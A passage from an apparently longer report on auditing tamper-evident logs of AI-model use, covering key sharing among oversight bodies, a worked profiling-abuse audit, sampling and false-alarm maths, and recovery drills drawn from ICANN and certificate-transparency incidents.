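A better division uses the same three-of-five scheme as Larkmoor's, with one holder receiving two shares:

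| Holder | Shares |
|---|---|
| The special court, when two judges on a panel of three agree | 2 |
| The department's inspector general | 1 |
| The intelligence committee's senior member from the majority party | 1 |
| The committee's senior member from the minority party | 1 |

The court can open an entry with any one of the others, but not alone. Without the court, the other three must all agree. If the inspector general and the majority member are both under the president's influence, they still need the court or the minority member to help them open an entry in secret. If each of those two has a 5% chance of being corruptible, as assumed earlier, the chance that at least one would help is 9.75%. The court and the minority member can together open an entry even if the president objects.

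GAO gets no share because a president might argue that opening classified entries is an executive power. The Supreme Court held in 1986 that Congress can't give such powers to the head of GAO, because Congress can remove him. GAO's storage site and audits are less open to this challenge.

A president could object to the arrangement on similar grounds. In 1988 the Supreme Court wrote that the president's authority to control access to national security information comes primarily from the Constitution. The government could cite that passage against any law that gave keys to judges and legislators. Supporters could answer that judges and congressional committees have handled classified material for decades, and that Congress funds the networks. No court has decided such a case. A president could also set up the arrangement voluntarily, but could then cancel it at any time.

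### When the suspect controls the release

Suppose the department's first plan had put its secretary in charge of release orders, because he is responsible for its secrets. The software reports Hale's request about the eleven journalists, which Hale made on the secretary's instructions. The secretary doesn't answer the request for a release order. The key holders act only on valid orders, so dividing the key among them doesn't help, however carefully it was done.

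The power to issue orders therefore has to sit outside the department. If the court has it, the secretary can still try several things:

- He can ask the president to dismiss the inspector general. This is a realistic threat, since President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general in one night in January 2025. The court and the minority member still have the three shares they need.
- He can move the entry into a restricted program and say that the judges have no access to it. The law has to give the key holders access to every entry in the log because of their office, whatever label the department puts on it.
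- He can say that opening the entry would endanger people in the field. This may be true, so one judge should be able to read the entry alone and delay its release for up to 30 days at a time.
- He can have the logging server switched off. The next hourly root would then fail to arrive, and everyone who expected it would know.
- He can tell Hale to use a model on some other network. As with Voss's copied model, the log would show nothing.

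The court could also be the suspect. Suppose its clerks use the department's model to summarize surveillance applications, and someone alleges that a judge approved forty of them after reading only the summaries. The court would have to authorize the release of evidence against itself. The other three holders could open the entries without the court, but any one of them could block this by refusing. The executive would also gain a way to read the private work of a court that supervises it.

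Encrypting each branch's own entries under a separate key would be better, much as Larkmoor does for its legal department. For the court's entries, a panel of retired judges could take over the court's two shares and its power to issue orders. For entries by congressional staff, the court would keep its role, and former members from each party would replace the two committee members. The affected branch should also learn that someone has opened its entries. The 2024 surveillance law set a precedent by requiring the FBI to tell members of Congress promptly when it searches for their names, unless telling them would impede an investigation.

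These substitutes need some independence. The Chief Justice alone chooses the judges of the existing surveillance court. A panel chosen the same way would have a weakness that Larkmoor avoided by refusing to let one person pick its key holders.

If the president, the majority party and the court all protect Hale, the minority member has only one share and can't open anything. Dividing the key differently wouldn't help, because every other holder is on the same side. But the roots are already outside the department and GAO has the encrypted entries, so the evidence can be kept until an election or a retirement changes who holds the shares. The holders therefore shouldn't erase their shares after two years, the way Larkmoor's holders do. A president can serve for eight years, so the department's log would need to last at least nine.

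## Rehearsing an audit and finding its failures

On 2 June, an employee in Larkmoor's communications department contacts the audit firm. She says her boss, Grant Ellery, used a company model in mid-May to build files on people who criticize Larkmoor, including two journalists and a former engineer. Company rules forbid this. The auditor has a name and must find the entries, unlike in the Voss case, which started with a suspicious entry and no name.

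### From complaint to finding

The table shows what each party learns at each step:

| Date | Step | Auditor | Key holders | Company | Ellery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 June | The employee complains | The accusation, his name and rough dates | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| 3 June | The firm checks that the log is intact | Matching roots and a valid consistency proof | A request for a root from May | A routine request for a proof | Nothing |
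| 5 June | The arbitrator links his name to a pseudonym | Person 118 made 412 entries from 11 to 22 May | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| 12 June | Software in sealed hardware reads the 412 entries | Nine flags | Order 8, with entry numbers but no name | The committee's vote on order 8, and a large download | A public notice of order 8 |
| 18 June | The board committee approves order 9 | The order | The order | The rule and nine entry numbers, but no name | A public notice of order 9 |
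| 22 June | Three key holders contribute to the decryption | Nine entries in full | No text | No text | Nothing |
| 6 July | The firm questions Ellery | His explanation | Nothing | His name | Notice of the audit, and copies of his entries |
| 20 July | The firm reports | Its own finding, after which it deletes the text | The closing date | The finding | The finding, and how to appeal |

Computing takes less than one of these 48 days. The rest is spent waiting for people to vote, answer messages and give their side.

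The outside arbitrator keeps the list of pseudonyms, so the directors again vote without knowing the person's name. The firm again hides its target from the log staff, this time by downloading all roughly 260,000 encrypted entries from those twelve days. The public notice of order 8 gives the number of entries only as "more than 100". If it gave the exact number, 412, Ellery could count his own requests and recognize himself.

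The routine fields narrow the search from 2 million entries to 412, but they don't show anything wrong. Ellery used an ordinary model with refusal training and claimed no exemption, so every proof about those entries is valid, and software has to read the entries themselves. The plan both sides signed in April already covers the rule on profiling, so the firm doesn't need to reveal a new question to anyone at Larkmoor.

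Three of the nine flagged entries turn out to be harmless, including a summary of a journalist's articles before an interview. The other six contain questions about the debts, families and past disputes of five critics. One of these six entries shares a session number with an entry that the software missed, so the auditor asks for order 10 and receives the missed entry on 30 June. In it, Ellery asks which critic would be easiest to pressure.

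Ellery says he was preparing for hostile interviews. The log can't show whether that is true, but the hash of a file he saved matches that of an attachment in Larkmoor's email system that he sent to a private investigator on 21 May. The firm finds that seven entries broke the rule.

The case also exposes a gap in Larkmoor's contract. Larkmoor must notify people whose words an auditor has read, but the five critics wrote none of these entries, so nobody has to tell them that the files exist. The contract should let the arbitrator decide whether to tell them.

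### How many entries a random sample needs

Suppose the employee had kept quiet, and the firm had read a random sample of the quarter's 2 million entries instead. Suppose also that 40 of those entries broke a rule. If the firm reads n entries, the chance that it misses all 40 is very close to:

(1 − n/2,000,000)^40

For a 95% chance of including at least one violation, the chance of missing all 40 has to fall to 0.05. The fortieth root of 0.05 is 0.928, so the firm would have to read 7.2% of the log, or about 144,000 entries. At a minute each, that would take 2,400 hours, and the sample would contain only about three of the violations on average. For the same chance of including at least one of Ellery's seven entries, the firm would have to read almost 700,000 entries.

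Sampling from a smaller group helps if the violations are in it. If all 40 violations were among the 20,000 sessions under exemptions, the firm would need to read only about 1,440 entries. But sampling only those sessions could not have caught Ellery.

### What false alarms cost

Software could read the whole log instead, but as in the search for Voss, most of its flags would be wrong. Profiling is especially hard to tell from honest work, since communications staff write about journalists all day. So suppose the software catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 1% of harmless entries, which is ten times the rate assumed earlier:

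| | Whole log | Ellery's twelve days |
|---|---|---|
| Entries | 2,000,000 | 412 |
| Violations | 40 | 7 |
| Correct flags expected | 36 | 6 |
| False flags expected | 20,000 | 4 |
| Chance that a flag is correct | 0.18% | About 60% |

Both columns use the same software. Their results differ because the complaint points to a group in which one entry in 59 is a violation, instead of one in 50,000.

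The committee would need about ten working years to review every flag from the whole log. If it opened 100 flags at random, it would have about a one in six chance of finding a violation. By then, the directors might well have stopped reading the requests carefully.

False alarms, such as Voss's flag, also harm the people they concern. Under order 7, the auditor found nearly all of her 400 examples, lightly edited, in the training data of a registered test model, and none in Larkmoor's next release. Voss still learned in June that two strangers had read her request. After the finding, the auditor no longer had good grounds to open the entries from her other ten nights, though it doesn't prove that her work on those nights was innocent.

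### Five tests

Larkmoor should run these tests before anyone relies on the log, and repeat them at least once a year:

| Test | Pass | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Alter a stored test entry | The audit firm identifies the entry within a day, without a hint | The firm notices only when it opens the entry, or a monitor records the mismatch but alerts nobody |
| Withhold key shares | With two holders silent, the other three open a test entry within 72 hours. With three silent, it stays closed | A holder can't find a share, or somebody gets in without three holders |
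| Plant 100 known violations | Software that supposedly catches 90% flags at least 85, and the auditor follows them up | The software misses more, or people recognize the planted entries |
| Submit an order that is too broad | Every key holder refuses and explains why | Any holder contributes, even if too few do so to open anything |
| Restore the log from a backup | The restored tree matches the last published root before the server accepts new entries | Nobody can produce a consistency proof from the last root to the new one |

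The first test checks the stored entries as well as the hourly roots, because a server can keep publishing the correct root while its disk holds an altered entry. Detecting this requires hashing the stored entries and rebuilding the tree. The audit firm can do this every night without decrypting anything, since the tree is built from the encrypted text.

The alarm also has to reach a person. In July 2025, parts of a public certificate log run by the internet company Cloudflare went missing. Valenta (2025), in *Cloudflare Raio and Nimbus2027 log shards*, wrote that the company's monitor had detected and recorded the problem but had not issued an alert. When Google rehearsed using emergency credentials, its engineers tested whether they could get in while the normal access system was down, and its detection team confirmed that the right alert fired.

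For the fourth test, the three directors could sign an order for everything the communications department wrote in May. The signatures would be genuine, so a key holder who checked nothing else would comply. The arbitrator should withhold the encrypted entries from the auditor during the test, so that nobody can read them even if three key holders contribute.

### Planting violations

The Houston Forensic Science Center, which analyzes evidence for the city's police, has tested its staff with fake cases since 2015. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes how the center's quality division invents suspects, prepares evidence such as blood samples with a known alcohol level, and submits it through the police property room. By 2018 the center aimed for fake cases to make up about 5% of each section's work.

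By the end of 2018 the division had submitted 973 fake cases and the analysts had finished 901, all satisfactorily. They recognized 51 as fakes, from clues such as handwriting too neat for a police officer and fingerprints on a crowbar where nobody would normally hold it. One examiner correctly suspected a fake because the gun "smelled familiar", although she had never examined that gun. The laboratory rewarded correct guesses with a gift card, charged $1 for wrong ones, and used the analysts' reasons to make later fakes more convincing.

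The laboratory made mistakes despite its perfect score. In one fake case, a supervisor and an analyst both overlooked a ticked box asking for a fingerprint test, and the laboratory added a third check. The testers also made mistakes, such as contaminating a cocaine sample with methamphetamine. Larkmoor should therefore check its planted entries for errors before concluding that the software missed one.

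Surprise matters because people may work differently when they know they are being tested. Hundl and colleagues cite a 1977 study in which laboratories made more errors on disguised samples than on announced ones. If Larkmoor tells the audit firm which week the planted entries will arrive, Larkmoor will learn only how the firm performs in a week when it expects a test.

At Larkmoor, the university group could write the violations and have volunteers among the 400 privileged users submit them. The group should publish a commitment to the full list at the start of the quarter and open it at the end, so it can't quietly drop the entries the software missed. The commitment also prevents someone like Ellery from claiming afterwards that his requests were part of a test.

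Monitors routinely test public certificate logs with planted entries. The tool *ct-woodpecker* submits test certificates to a live log and measures how long the log takes to add them to its tree. In its *Certificate Transparency Log Policy*, Google asks log operators to accept certificates from its monitoring system and warns them to expect checks throughout the log's lifetime. Google's Chrome team aims to respond to problems within 24 hours, according to *How Chrome Monitors CT Logs* (Acer, 2025). These tests can reveal a log that drops entries, but a log of AI use also needs planted entries that test whether anyone notices abuse.

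### Jammed safes and missing shares

The best-documented key drills concern the internet's naming system. When a computer looks up a website's address, it can check a chain of signatures that leads back to one master key. ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates internet names, keeps this key in two secure facilities, in California and Virginia. About four times a year, staff and outside volunteers meet at one of the facilities to use the key.

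On 11 February 2020, the day before one of these ceremonies, staff tried to upgrade the lock on a safe and found that the safe would not open. APNIC's *Drilling for the KSK* (2020) reports that the organizers expected the repair to take a few hours, but it took two days. *Root KSK Management in 2020* (Davies, 2020) puts the drilling at about 20 hours. This was the first time in ten years of ceremonies that the team had needed its standby day.

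Two months later, the pandemic kept the key holders from traveling. Four of the seven sent their credentials to stand-ins in Los Angeles and watched by video. The ceremony produced signatures covering nine months instead of the usual three, so that the next one could be held later. Davies observes that spreading roles around the world to prevent collusion makes this kind of emergency much harder to handle.

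Everyone physically present at that ceremony worked for ICANN or its affiliate. Larkmoor shouldn't copy that solution, because ICANN can replace its signing key if it detects misuse, but Larkmoor can't make someone forget an entry they have read. If too few of its key holders can act, the auditor should wait.

A missing holder can cause trouble even when the others have enough shares. Seven people hold shares of the key to ICANN's encrypted backups, and any four can recover it. One of them, the security researcher Dan Kaminsky, died in April 2021. ICANN's *DNSSEC and Security Workshop (3 of 3)* (2021) recounts that neither ICANN nor his family knew where he kept his share. After months of searching, his family flew to New York and had a bank drill open his safe deposit box, where the share was still in its sealed bag from 2010.

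Nobody had tested any of the seven recovery shares since 2010, and issuing a new set required all seven holders to meet. ICANN also recognized that it kept the backups in the same buildings as the machines they were supposed to replace. IANA, the part of ICANN that manages the key, now asks the holders in its *Trusted Community Representative Roles* to prove every year that they still have their cards, and to have the cards tested or updated every five years. They should also be ready for an emergency ceremony on 48 to 72 hours' notice. At a ceremony in April 2024, two of the holders were replaced and the recovery credentials were reissued, according to IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 53 Day 1* (2024).

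Larkmoor's monthly test openings would reveal a lost share much sooner, as similar tests would have done before the cryptologists' 2025 election. Larkmoor still needs an emergency contact for each holder, because for the first week it can't tell whether a holder who doesn't respond has died or is on holiday.

Drills should also check whether the recovery instructions depend on the system that has failed. *Building Secure and Reliable Systems* (Adkins, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) describes a 2012 outage of Google's internal password manager. The system had run for five years without an outage, and the engineer on call had never dealt with its failures. Restarting it required a smart card from a safe, but the combination to one of the safes was stored in the password manager. Staff eventually used a power drill on that safe. Larkmoor's key holders should keep the recovery instructions and each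 other's phone numbers on paper.

### Backups that split the log

Restoring a log from a backup can make an honest company look as if it tampered with the log. Suppose Larkmoor backs up its log at midnight and the server fails at 14:00. The backup lacks about 13,000 entries that the published roots already cover. If the restored server starts accepting new entries, they take the places of the missing ones, and no consistency proof can connect the new tree to the old roots. An auditor would see the same failure if Larkmoor had deliberately deleted those fourteen hours of entries.

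The server should therefore compare the root of its restored tree with the latest root held by an outsider, and refuse new entries until the two match. Larkmoor needs a second, continuously updated copy to recover the missing entries. If some can't be recovered, it should publish a statement of the loss, close the damaged log and start a new one.

Ayer's *Learning from Certificate Transparency Log Failures* counts 23 failures of certificate logs between 2016 and 2025, 16 of them fatal to the log. In four of the fatal cases, a log published roots that contradicted each other. One of these happened in 2017, when the security company Venafi botched a recovery after an outage at its storage provider. The other three involved test systems. One operator reused a live log's key for a test log, and another connected a test log to live storage, which affected two logs. Larkmoor should therefore rehearse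 restores on a separate machine that has its own signing key.

Moving a log to another database can also lose data. Porada (2021) reports in *2021-12-08 Oak CT Log Database Migration Post-mortem* that the certificate authority Let's Encrypt found rows missing after such a move and recovered them from the original copy. Larkmoor should keep the old copy until somebody has rebuilt the tree from the new one.

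In 2025 the certificate company DigiCert found that an overloaded log had lost entries, and recommended retiring it (Blevins (2025), in *DigiCert working to address log issues*). Retiring a log is tolerable for certificates because browsers generally require proof from more than one, but Larkmoor has only one log. Ayer recommends that a log not confirm an entry until it has signed and stored a root that covers it, and estimates that this and his other recommendations would have prevented 12 to 18 of the 23 failures. Larkmoor already saves each entry before it returns the model's output. To follow Ayer's advice, it would also have to sign and store a new root before returning the output, even though it publishes roots only once an hour.

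### A checklist for judging someone else's scheme

A legislator, director or journalist who has to judge a scheme can ask its builders these questions:

| Question | Good answer | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Who can use the model without creating an entry? | Nobody, and separate records of processor use and file transfers support this | "Only a few trusted staff" |
| Who outside the organization holds the roots? | Several bodies with different interests, which compare them | One firm that the organization pays |
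| Can you prove that today's log extends a root from six months ago? | A consistency proof within minutes | An explanation instead of a proof |
| Who chose the key holders and supplied their devices? | Different people, and the holders bought their own devices | The chief executive or the IT department |
| If the leaders are corrupt, how many others do they need to open an entry or block an order? | A number for each | A figure that assumes every holder is independent |
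| When did the holders last open a test entry with some of them absent? | Within the past few months, with a record of how long it took | "We have never needed to" |
| Who decides on a release order if the usual decision-maker is the suspect? | A named outsider | The suspect's deputy |
| Which orders have the key holders refused? | At least one, even if it was a test | None |
| How many planted violations did the software catch, and who planted them? | A recent figure from an independent group | Results on examples that the builders wrote |
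| How many of the opened entries were harmless? | A published share, updated after each order | No record |
| Who learns that an auditor has read an entry? | The user and any affected customer, by a fixed deadline | Nobody, or whoever the organization chooses |
| What happened when you last restored a backup? | The tree matched a root held outside | Nobody has tried |
| Which abuses would this log miss? | A specific list, including copied models and use on other networks | "None" |
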